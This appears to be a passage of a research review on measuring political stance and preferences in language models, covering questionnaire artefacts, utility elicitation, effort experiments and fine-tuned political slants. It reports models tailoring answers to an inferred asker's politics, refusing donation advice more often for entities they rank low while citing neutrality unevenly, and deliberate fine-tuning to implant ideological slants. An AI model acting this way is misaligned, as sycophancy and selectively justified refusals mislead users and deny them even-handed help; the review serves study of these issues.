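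Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, put nine models, including GPT-5, under more pressure. They asked about 24 issues, such as the war in Ukraine and the status of Tibet, then reversed the question, added arguments or translated the prompt. The models kept their stance under every treatment in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19, so part of the instability that Röttger and colleagues found may have been peculiar to small, older models such as Mistral. Every model kept its stance under every treatment on a few issues, including the blockade of Qatar, and I find it hard to call those answers products of the questionnaire.

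The most serious problem for current models may be that their answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of 500 Pew survey questions that divide the US parties. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", the range fell to 14–43%. It rose only to 85–93% when the speaker was a progressive Democrat, and barely changed when the speaker was an academic researcher.

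Törnberg and Schimmel think the ordinary prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which answer the person asking would like to hear, without giving that person an identity, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. They acknowledge that such reports may not reflect what produces a model's answers, and they accept that the models lean left under the ordinary prompt. But their results make it hard to treat that lean as a fixed position that a conservative user would also encounter.

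A single score can also hide the range of positions a model will argue for. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write short essays on the Political Compass propositions, first with no assigned role and then in eight extreme political roles. An LLM judge rated the essays. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both scored close to the centre with no role, but across the roles GPT-4's positions covered 45% of the chart and DeepSeek-V2's only 6%. Training could presumably change this range without changing the default position.

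Sakhawat and colleagues also had 26 models label 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, and measured how far the labels departed from published ratings. The models' questionnaire scores didn't significantly predict these errors. This gives sceptics only limited evidence that the scores matter little outside the questionnaire, because 26 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship and labelling other people's articles gives a model little opportunity to act on a political preference.

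### What cancels in a comparison

Much of this criticism has less force against tests of an implanted preference. The tester needs to know only whether training changed the free-market model's position, not what that position is. Subtracting the matched control's score from the model's removes any bias that the questionnaire introduces equally in both, so a questionnaire that is poor at placing a model on a chart may still be good at detecting a change.

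Political questionnaires can detect the effects of deliberate training. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models towards several political positions and compared their Political Compass scores. For one pair of positions, the average gap on the test grew from 2.44 points before fine-tuning to 7.38 after.

The earlier example can show what the subtraction does. Suppose that in a share h of runs the model picks "A" without regard to content, and that in the remaining runs it agrees with the free-market proposition with probability p. Then h measures the answering habit and p the opinion. The model's measured agreement is

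- h + (1 − h)p when "agree" is option A
- (1 − h)p when "agree" is option B
- h/2 + (1 − h)p on average over the two orders.

The model that picked "A" in 70% of runs fits this description with h = 0.4 and p = 0.5. If two copies share the same h, the difference in how often they choose an option is (1 − h) times the difference in their opinions, whichever order the options appear in. The habit adds nothing to this difference but shrinks it. A real change of 30 percentage points in p shows up as 18 points when h is 0.4, and as only 3 when h is 0.9. A test that finds no difference between two small models may therefore show only that both have a strong habit of picking one letter.

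The table works through some invented cases.

| Copy | h | p | Agreement, "agree" as A | Agreement, "agree" as B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.4 | 0.5 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Changed opinion, same habit | 0.4 | 0.8 | 88% | 48% | 68% |
| Same opinion, changed habit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Left-leaning control | 0.4 | 0.3 | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Left-leaning, changed habit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 72% | 12% | 42% |

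### When training changes the habit

The cancellation fails if training changes how a model answers questionnaires. In the third row of the table, training has strengthened the model's bias towards option A but has not changed its opinion. When "agree" is option A, this copy appears to have moved 10 points towards free markets. Balancing the order of the options removes this false result.

Averaging over both orders isn't enough for a model that already leans to one side. In the last two rows, a left-leaning model's opinion stays the same while its habit strengthens. Its average still appears to move 4 points to the right, because answers that ignore the content pull its score towards 50%. Many assistants lean left on these questionnaires, so anything that makes their answers less sensitive to content can look like a move to the right.

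A tester can check for this by reporting how often each copy picks "A" across both orders. In this simple model the rate is h + (1 − h)/2, which doesn't depend on opinion. It is 70% for the left-leaning control and 80% for the copy with the changed habit. The tester can then solve for p, which is 0.3 for both. Real models won't follow the formula exactly, but if two copies clearly differ in how often they pick "A", a difference in their scores may not be political.

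Training can also change whether a model answers at all. Zephyr and Mistral's own assistant are both built on Mistral 7B. Without an instruction forcing a choice, Zephyr never picked an option, while versions of Mistral's assistant picked one more than 70% of the time. Terry similarly suspected that training on sports teams had taught his models to express opinions. If the control answers in 50 of 100 runs and agrees in 25, while the free-market model answers in 90 and agrees in 45, agreement rises from 25% to 45% of all runs, even though both models agree in half of their answers. Dividing by the number of answers solves this problem only if the questions the control declined resemble the ones it answered. An open question that allows the model to stay neutral would directly show the change in willingness to give an opinion.

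The same applies to the influence of the person asking and to a habit of agreeing, which a tester can detect by including reversed propositions. If slanted training made a model less responsive to its user, its answers could move right under the ordinary prompt because it had stopped giving those that a supposedly left-leaning researcher would want. Testing both copies with a conservative asker and a progressive one would help distinguish this from a new opinion.

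*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that these interactions occur. It found that fine-tuning and prompt wording interact, so the measured effect of training depends on how the researcher asks. A matched control won't fully cancel a bias that varies in this way, so a tester has to repeat the comparison under several wordings. The paper also found that fine-tuning on political datasets and fine-tuning on neutral ones both changed models' scores, with no difference in the size or direction of the shift attributable to political content. This is another reason to use a matched control. It doesn't contradict the large shifts from deliberately slanted answers, because the paper's political datasets weren't written to promote one side.

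### Developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published political-bias tests in October and November 2025 that avoid the multiple-choice format. In OpenAI's test, its models answer political questions in neutral and slanted wordings, and an LLM judge rates the replies for several kinds of bias, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully or amplifying the user's slant. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A judge compares the two replies for even-handedness, and also checks for refusals and whether each reply acknowledges the other side.

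These tests are closer to the evaluations that Röttger and colleagues recommend, because people ask assistants for essays and explanations. They also measure something different from a position on a chart. A model with a strong lean could pass Anthropic's comparison by arguing both sides equally well, and a centrist model could fail by refusing requests from one side. But both tests use an LLM judge to score text. The free-market model might write equally good essays for and against rent control and still auction every parking permit.

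## The view that stated preferences do not drive behaviour

A questionnaire can measure a preference accurately even if the preference affects nothing outside the questionnaire. Someone who holds this view can accept that the free-market model ranks a tax cut above a public housing scheme however the tester words the question or orders the options. They doubt that the ranking influences the model's advice about buses or its scoring of grant applications.

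People who rank an outcome highly are usually willing to do some work for it. A language model could plausibly rank outcomes without being willing to work for them. Its training text contains many comparisons of better and worse outcomes, so it can learn to answer questions about them consistently without those preferences affecting how well it writes an essay.

Some of the rankings, which presumably no developer intended, would be alarming if they did guide behaviour. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, reports that models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians.

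### Turning pairwise choices into utilities

To find such a ranking, researchers ask a language model to choose between the outcomes in thousands of pairs, then fit a number, called a utility, to each outcome. Zhou and Ackerman used a Thurstonian model, a statistical method named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which Mazeika and colleagues had already applied to language models in 2025.

The method assumes that each outcome i has an average utility uᵢ, and that its value at the moment of choice varies randomly around this average with variance σᵢ². The respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The probability of picking i over j is then

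P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Two outcomes with equal utility give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows.

Suppose the free-market model compares a tax cut, a rent voucher scheme and a public housing scheme. For simplicity, suppose also that every variance is 0.5, so the square root of the sum of any two is 1. The model picks the tax cut over the vouchers in 69% of runs, a utility gap of 0.5, and the vouchers over public housing in 84%, a gap of 1.0. If all three outcomes lie on one scale, the gap between the tax cut and public housing must be 1.5, and the model should pick the tax cut in about 93% of runs. Setting the average utility to zero gives 0.67 for the tax cut, 0.17 for the vouchers and −0.83 for public housing.

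The third comparison tests coherence. If the model picked the tax cut over public housing in only half the runs, no set of three utilities would fit its choices well. With more than a hundred outcomes, researchers can fit the utilities to some pairs and check how well they predict the rest.

Zhou and Ackerman did this for seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds involved saving the lives of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, and animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of 136 policy proposals. They fitted utilities to 95% of the pairs, and these utilities predicted the models' choices on the remaining 5% with an average accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy among the 28 combinations of model and kind of outcome was 0.889.

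Some of that accuracy comes from comparing numbers. The outcomes about saving lives varied in how many were saved as well as in who or what was saved, and the models almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer. But this can't explain the policy rankings, where accuracy still averaged 0.921. Those rankings look political. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a $2 trillion Green New Deal a utility of +2.02 and a nationwide ban on abortion a utility of −2.65.

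### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would write better for an outcome they had ranked highly. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's piece won. The prompt had two versions, identical except that one named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other named one from the bottom third.

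The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The blind panels of LLM judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts, 75 for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome.

When the judges had a preference, they chose the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). This rate ranged across the four tasks from 47.9% for translation to 53.8% for grant abstracts. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage for the preferred outcome.

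The judges tied on more than half the pairs. Zhou and Ackerman excluded these ties from the win rates, which left an average of about 138 pairs per combination. With the correction for 28 comparisons, a combination needed a win rate of roughly 64% to count as positive, so finding no positive results among the 28 rules out only large effects. The pooled result is stronger evidence because even the top of its interval is a small average effect.

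A null result could also mean that the models always write equally well, or that the judges can't tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman tested both possibilities with a positive control. They kept the competition, fixed the prize as a healthcare project at a children's hospital, and added an appeal for maximum effort to one of the two prompts. The judges preferred the text written with the appeal in 76.8% of decided pairs, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations, with all three exceptions in translation. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

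The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **The prizes were too similar.** Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce higher win rates. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.03 per unit of utility, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.
- **The models were already doing their best.** Texts written for preferred outcomes were no better than those written with the ordinary children's hospital prompt, which the appeal for effort easily beat.
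- **The models had no chance to think about the prize.** Allowing them to reason before writing their essays made no difference.
- **Writing was the wrong kind of task.** On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a dispreferred one and 57.3% with no prize.

The prompts told the models not to mention the competition and to focus solely on the task, which might have discouraged any influence from the prize, but another of Zhou and Ackerman's experiments makes this unlikely. They tied success to harmful causes, chosen because developers had probably trained models to avoid supporting them, and compared the results with those from a competition that had no sponsor. The texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, and only 29.9% for grant abstracts, even after the researchers removed refusals.

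Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they elicited don't act as incentives, and their evidence supports that for these seven models, which didn't include the most capable ones available. Ordinary differences in utility had no detectable effect, but the models wrote worse for harmful causes, which their developers had probably trained them against. This shows that what happens if a model succeeds can affect how well it works.

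### Advice about donations and performance on tasks

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) compares preferences with several kinds of behaviour in the same models. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers tested five frontier models from two companies, without naming them, on 72 entities to which a user might donate money. They don't say what kind of entities these were.

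First, the researchers measured each model's preferences in two ways. They asked it which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world, for all 2,556 possible pairs, and separately asked it to rank 36 entities directly. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. As a check, the models also sorted the entities alphabetically, and this order was almost uncorrelated with their preferences.

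In new conversations, a simulated user said they had won the lottery and asked which of two entities should receive a donation. The models' recommendations correlated with their earlier rankings at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The prompts never told the models to act on their own preferences.

These figures are weaker evidence against the idle-preference view than they look, because the preference question and the donation question are nearly the same. A model that has named the entity with the most positive impact would probably recommend it to someone who wants to donate. When dividing the money, the model is even asked to give larger amounts to "more useful" entities. The recommendation is a decision, but it follows almost directly from the stated opinion.

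The results on refusals are stronger evidence, because how often a model declines to answer is more than a restatement of its ranking. To get enough answers for the main comparison, Slama and colleagues had used prompts that made the models begin with a compliant phrase. When they removed these phrases and counted the attempts needed to get a recommendation, all five models refused more often for entities they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

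The models were more likely to refuse when a user asked about a low-ranked entity, and they also gave different reasons for refusing. In three models, between 51% and 61% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of entities described donating as a personal decision, compared with 96% to 99% for the highest-ranked quarter. Between 27% and 30% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter said the model had to stay neutral, compared with 1% or 2% for the highest-ranked quarter.

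The evidence that preferences affect how well the models worked is much weaker. Slama and colleagues gave them 9,427 yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test. The user told the model that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred. A third tended to be less accurate, though this was significant only on a second set of questions, and the other two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest positive correlation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least and most preferred entities.

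Refusals on the same test were just as mixed. One model refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low, another when it would go to one it ranked high, and a third showed no significant pattern. The two models from the other company didn't refuse at all. The model that refused more for low-ranked entities sometimes objected that answering would be cheating, which should apply equally to every beneficiary.

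For longer work, the models used software tools to complete 53 general assistant tasks and 16 hacking puzzles, and donations again depended on success. Slama and colleagues found no significant differences between each model's five most preferred entities and its five least preferred. But they acknowledge that the test was too small to detect minor effects, so it can't show that the models worked equally hard for both groups.

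Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference between advice and performance. Training that rewards helpfulness may push a model towards the right answer whoever benefits, which would hide a preference that could reappear in a less clear-cut task. Or the rankings may be shallow associations learned from text, strong enough to settle a comparison but too weak to affect much else. The study's results don't show which explanation is right. They are also only correlations, so what a model learned about an entity in general could have produced both its ranking and its advice.

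### Comparing statements with choices in a scenario

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Several studies report large gaps between the two in language models, which seem to support the view that stated preferences do not drive behaviour. However, most of these studies measure the revealed preference by the model's answer to another multiple-choice question.

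Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) introduced a test called ValueActionLens in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They asked models whether they agreed with each of 56 values, such as equality or social power, in 132 settings that combined a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. The models then picked one of two written actions, one expressing the value and the other rejecting it, but the choice had no consequences.

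Shen and colleagues report poor alignment between models' stated values and chosen actions, with F1 scores of 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo out of a possible 1. Here, F1 measures only how well the two tasks agree about the values a model rejects. The models accepted most values, so a few mismatches could lower the score sharply. Across all 7,392 combinations of value and setting, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in only 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. If a model accepted 75% of values in each task independently, the two would disagree in 37.5% of cases. The stated values therefore predicted the choices fairly well, though far from perfectly.

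Some mismatches also depend on how Shen and colleagues linked actions to values. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected social power but picked an action in which a team leader makes decisions, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. The researchers count this as a gap, although the action could equally describe ordinary management.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about 23 general principles, using ten wordings of each question, and then gave them specific scenarios with two options. They measured the deviation as

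D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle when asked directly)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of this comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, although it made choices in the scenarios.

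Again, the behaviour is answering A or B, and some of the scenarios don't test the stated principle. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between two women. The first answer is a belief about people and the second is a guess about a character, so a difference between them doesn't show that the model ignores its own preference. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, also objects to these role-play prompts.

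When Gu and colleagues replaced Peter with Kate in the same scenarios and made the potential partners men, GPT-4.1 switched from choosing the more attractive person to choosing the one with the higher income. It justified this choice by compatibility and didn't mention gender. Changing one detail of a scenario can therefore reveal an influence that the model's explanation omits.

The size of the gap also depends on whether a model is allowed to decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, then choose between actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas involving those values. The researchers ranked the values separately from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

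When the models had to choose every time, the correlation between their stated preferences and their decisions varied widely from model to model. Mahajan and colleagues then let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and ranked preferences using only the questions where a model chose one option over the other. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, so many of the preferences in the forced version were probably weak or absent.

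Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to near zero or below for many models. Many of these models declined to choose in most dilemmas, which left too few choices for a reliable ranking. The same model could therefore show a strong link between statements and choices, or almost none, depending on where neutral answers are allowed. This is another reason to report how often each copy of the free-market model declines to choose.

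Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it answered the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away. Even an explicit statement of a model's priorities may have little effect on its choices when 16 values are involved.

### Preferences inferred from play

Strategic games are closer to real decisions because each move affects what other players receive. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) used three games in which individual and shared interests conflict. In one, a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. The models also completed 15 standard tests of economic preferences, such as concern for others or for the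 environment.

A move in a game doesn't reveal a preference directly. A player who contributes little may be selfish, or may care about the group but fail to think beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the models' preferences together with their decision-making habits. In one part of their method, the value of taking action a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δV(s′)]

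where E stands for the expected value, ΔU is the immediate change in utility, V(s′) is the value of the situation that follows, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 that shows how much later consequences count. If δ is 0, a model that values the environment may still exhaust a shared resource, because it gives no weight to later rounds. The method also allows for random errors and for a tendency to repeat the previous move.

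The preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict how the models played. But preferences and habits estimated together from one game did help predict play in the others. These results support the sceptics' doubts about questionnaires and similar tests, but they don't suggest that the models have no preferences that affect their choices. The standard tests may have missed some of the patterns that carried from game to game.

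*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used probes, simple statistical tools that read a model's internal activity, to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would pick. The probes identified an internal pattern that tracked the models' preferences as these changed across prompts and situations. According to a summary from MATS, an AI safety research programme, researchers could also use a probe trained on the ordinary assistant to steer the choices of other characters, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences. If manipulating a preference changes a model's choices, the preference helps drive them, though the choices here were again between two options.

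### Motivating effort and tilting a choice

Zhou and Ackerman's result concerns effort. Their prize had nothing to do with the content of the writing, so a preference could affect an essay only if the model connected a better essay with a better chance of winning, connected winning with the preferred outcome, and wrote better as a result.

A preference can affect a choice more directly when the favoured thing is one of the options. Suppose the free-market model has to pick between a rent voucher project and a public housing project. Let d be the voucher project's advantage in merit and b the model's bias towards vouchers. The Thurstonian formula, with the same simplification as before, gives

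P(voucher project) = Φ(d + b)

A bias of 0.5 raises the model's chance of picking the voucher project from 50% to 69% when the two projects are equally good. When the voucher project is clearly worse, with d at −2, the same bias raises that chance only from about 2% to 7%. A slight change in how the model weighs the options is enough to produce this effect, without planning or extra effort.

In the prize experiment, the judges compared two texts on the same task, and neither text involved a decision about the prize, so a bias such as b could not appear. If the foundation promised the free-market model a tax cut in return for a better shortlist, the shortlist might be no better than usual and still contain too many voucher projects.

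The results from Slama and colleagues fit this distinction. The same models, with the same rankings, favoured their preferred entities when recommending where to donate but didn't consistently do better work for them. The similarity between the preference question and the donation question weakens this comparison, but the refusals also fit the distinction.

Training can tilt a model's choices without giving it anything like a desire. A model trained on free-market answers might come to expect greater savings from private bus operators and recommend a tender for that reason. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues separate the influence of estimates from that of desires by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then calculate how heavily it must weigh different mistakes for that decision to make sense. A council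 officer would get slanted advice in either case, but a test for motivation alone would miss a slant that came from the model's estimates.

### The step to implanted preferences

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model to hold a particular preference. The models had acquired their rankings during ordinary training, though in the games Abels and colleagues also used prompts to give them 24 different sets of priorities. Applying the null results to the free-market model therefore means assuming that a preference implanted by fine-tuning influences behaviour no more than one acquired in ordinary training.

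The premise could be true, because fine-tuning on 200 written answers rewards the model only for producing similar answers. This might create a preference that appears only in the model's opinions. If so, there would be no reason to expect it to affect shortlists or code more than ordinary preferences do.

There are reasons to doubt this view. If Slama and colleagues are right that helpfulness training may suppress preferences, later fine-tuning could weaken that suppression while it adds the new preference. Fine-tuning could also change the whole character the model plays, as defenders of the general-outlook view argue, and its decisions might then change along with its opinions. And someone who wanted a model to favour a company could train it directly on decisions instead of opinions.

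The results for harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also count somewhat against the premise. If the models wrote worse for those causes because developers had trained them to avoid supporting such things, then deliberate training can make the quality of a model's work depend on who benefits, even where ordinary preferences don't. But the researchers chose the causes assuming this training had taken place, and didn't test whether it had.

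In the games, Abels and colleagues found that the priorities they set by prompt broadly showed up in the models' moves, although the effect's strength varied between models and games. So deliberately giving a model a preference can affect its choices. But a prompt is an explicit instruction that the model can follow at every move, and the free-market model would have no such instruction when it drew up the shortlist.

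## Whether a trained slant holds on new topics and in new formats

Suppose the free-market model's answers about policing have moved to the right, although its training data never mentioned policing. The training may have given it a single disposition that affects its answers on any subject. Or it may have taught the model many separate habits, such as one for tax questions and another for questions about regulation, and policing questions resemble some of the questions it was trained on. The difference matters for predicting the model's decisions, because a general disposition could plausibly affect a grant shortlist, which looks nothing like an economics question, but a habit tied to tax questions probably wouldn't.

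A trained slant can be tested for generalisation at three levels of difficulty. The easiest test uses unseen questions on a trained topic, such as questions about sales tax when the training answers covered corporation tax. Passing it shows that the model hasn't just memorised its training answers. A harder test uses a held-out topic, such as policing after training on economics alone. The hardest combines a held-out topic with a new answer format, so a model trained on multiple-choice economics questions has to write freely about policing. A slant that passes this test doesn't depend on one subject or on choosing from a list, but it has still been shown only in the model's stated opinions.

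### Feedback from two electorates

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran the two easier tests on three families of models in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They wanted to know whether models would drift apart politically if companies with politically different customers each trained on feedback from their own users. In a related experiment with human participants, Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude.

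The feedback came from simulated users. The researchers based these users' preferences on OpinionQA, the collection of Pew survey questions that Graham and colleagues also used. For each of 500 questions, the base model wrote several candidate answers, each choosing one of the listed options. A simulated Democrat preferred the answer whose option was most popular with real Democrats and rejected the one whose option was least popular. A simulated Republican did the same based on real Republicans' opinions. One copy of the model learned from users who were 90% Democratic, and the other from users who were 90% Republican. Both copies had the same questions and candidate answers, so each serves as a control with the opposite slant for the other.

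Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and it is a much stronger signal than a real company would receive. Their simulation also leaves out disagreement within each party.

The researchers then asked both copies 160 unseen questions, chosen because Democrats and Republicans answer them very differently. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each family. On average, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B.

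These percentages depend heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. With gentler training on the same kind of feedback, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, or five and six questions out of 160. In a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 increased the share from 20.6% to 32.9%, with the same questions and party mix.

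### Why divergence and direction are separate measures

The percentages above measure choice divergence, which is how often the two copies pick different answers, but not which way they differ. Suppose the copies disagree on 64 of the 160 questions, and the Democratic-trained copy gives the more Democratic answer on 32 of them and the more Republican answer on the other 32. Divergence would be 40%, but the feedback would have produced no overall slant. Something similar happened with Terry's sports-team models, which both moved well away from the base model without a clear partisan lean.

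To measure direction, Törnberg and colleagues gave each answer a political margin, the share of Democrats who chose it in the survey minus the share of Republicans who did:

m(a) = s_D(a) − s_R(a)

The directional gap on a question is then

Δ = m(answer of the Democratic-trained copy) − m(answer of the Republican-trained copy)

If 60% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans chose an option, its margin is +0.35. If the Democratic-trained copy picks that option and the other copy picks one with a margin of −0.30, Δ is 0.65. When both copies pick the same answer, Δ is zero. The average Δ over all questions was positive in every run for all three families, so the Democratic-trained copies' answers leaned more Democratic overall.

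The gap itself was fairly small. Törnberg and colleagues used it to set a parameter in a simulation of the AI market, and working backwards from that parameter gives a gap of about 0.01 after gentle training and between 0.02 and 0.05 after strong training. For Qwen, each question on which the copies differed therefore contributed at least 0.35 on average after gentle training, but no more than about 0.11 after strong training. This calculation is rough because the simulation figures come from a single matched comparison, while the 40.9% is an average over five runs. But it suggests that strong training changed many more of Qwen's answers, and that most of the extra changes had little political direction.

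### Removing a whole domain

In a harder test, Törnberg and colleagues removed one of four political domains from the training data, then tested the trained copies of the model only on that domain. Each run still trained on 500 questions from the rest of the survey.

| Domain removed | Questions taken out of the training pool | Test questions | Weight of one test question in the four-domain average |
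|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 43 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Government, democracy and media | 109 | 23–24 | about 1.0% |
| Economic policy and welfare | 177 | 31 | 0.8% |
| Culture, identity and immigration | 279 | 47–48 | 0.5% |

Qwen kept most of its political slant on domains left out of the slant training. Averaged over the four domains, its copies differed on 39.8% of questions in the original prompt format and 33.7% in an alternative one. The directional gap was positive in every run in both formats. In one format it was about two-thirds as large as the gap between copies trained on all the domains, and in the other it was more than four-fifths as large.

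In the other two families, the slant seems more tied to particular topics and formats. Mistral's slant carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS copies often gave different answers on the removed domains, but the political direction of those differences changed with the domain and the prompt format. GPT-OSS's directional gap weakened in the alternative format even on the ordinary unseen questions. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that the feedback produced patterns specific to each model rather than a coherent ideological shift.

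A model's slant can also come to depend on the user instead of the topic. In another experiment, Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on a balanced mix of feedback, with the user's party named in every example. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly 19–24% of unseen questions, while Qwen did so on 3–4%. This result is tentative because each model was trained only once, but it suggests that a model can learn from partisan feedback without adopting a fixed position. A test that never mentions the user would not detect this.

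### What five runs and eight questions can support

Törnberg and colleagues used a sign test to check whether the direction could be a coincidence. If the feedback had no political effect, the gap in each run would be as likely to come out negative as positive. The probability of five positive results is then

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031

Five positive runs out of five is the best possible result, so a one-sided test over five runs cannot give a p-value below 0.031. A two-sided test, which would also count five negative results as evidence, gives 0.0625 and misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Four positive runs out of five would have given a one-sided p-value of 6/32, or about 0.19.

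The evidence looks stronger when the families are combined. If all 15 runs are independent, the probability that every one is positive by chance is 1 in 32,768. The feedback therefore very likely had some effect in the expected direction, at least on the ordinary unseen questions. But a sign test doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would give the same result if every gap were ten times smaller.

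Divergence is harder to interpret because two copies trained on identical feedback may still end up somewhat different. Training involves random choices, and here each copy also received its own random draw of simulated users. Measuring this chance divergence would require pairs of copies trained on the same party mix, which the main experiment doesn't include. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat direction as the stronger evidence.

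One of their side experiments nearly supplies the missing comparison. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen model on feedback drawn entirely from the general survey population, with separate random draws for each copy. The copies differed on 3.8% of questions, with a directional gap of 0.009. With fully separate partisan audiences, the same model's figures were 31.9% and 0.057, so chance seems to explain only a small part of these larger figures. But this was a single run on a different model with different training settings, so a tester can't simply subtract 3.8 from Qwen's 40.9. The 3.8% result also means that the 3.1% divergence after gentle training could, on its own, be mostly chance.

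The results for removed domains also rest on few test questions. Foreign policy has only eight, so one changed answer moves that domain's divergence by 12.5 percentage points. Repeating the training doesn't help, because all five runs use the same eight questions. The average also weights domains equally, so one foreign-policy question counts about six times as much as one on culture or immigration.

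Some domains may not have been fully removed from the training data. Törnberg and colleagues describe a method that sorts questions into domains by keyword and assigns a question matching several domains to whichever comes first in a fixed order. If they used it for this test, a question about welfare for immigrants would go in the "culture and immigration" domain and stay in the training data when they removed the "economics and welfare" domain. Chen and colleagues were stricter in their earlier experiment and discarded training questions that touched on any of the other topics.

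### From answer letters to free text

The alternative prompt format in these tests still offered a list of options. A model that has learned only which option to select might write the same essays as it did before training.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found a similar result in Llama-3.2-1B. Jo wanted the model's multiple-choice answers to be as varied as the American public's. If 54% of people call education spending a top priority, for example, the model should give that answer a probability of 54%. Jo measured the remaining error with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move along the list of options, and how far, to match the public's answers.

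Jo trained a separate copy of the model on each of eight topics, including religion, gender, politics and COVID-19, and tested it on the others. The answers moved closer to the public's in all but one pairing of training and test topics. The largest improvements were between related topics, such as from politics or COVID-19 to trust in institutions. This pattern is consistent with the model learning topic-specific habits that spread to related topics.

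However, much of the improvement may have nothing to do with opinions. Jo also left the base model untrained and adjusted only its temperature, a setting that controls how evenly it spreads probability over the options. This reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, while training on a mixture of topics reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions. Adjusting the temperature therefore achieved more than half of the gain without changing how the model ranked the answers to any question. The cross-topic test compared each trained copy with the unadjusted base model, so a copy could have improved on religion just by becoming less certain about everything.

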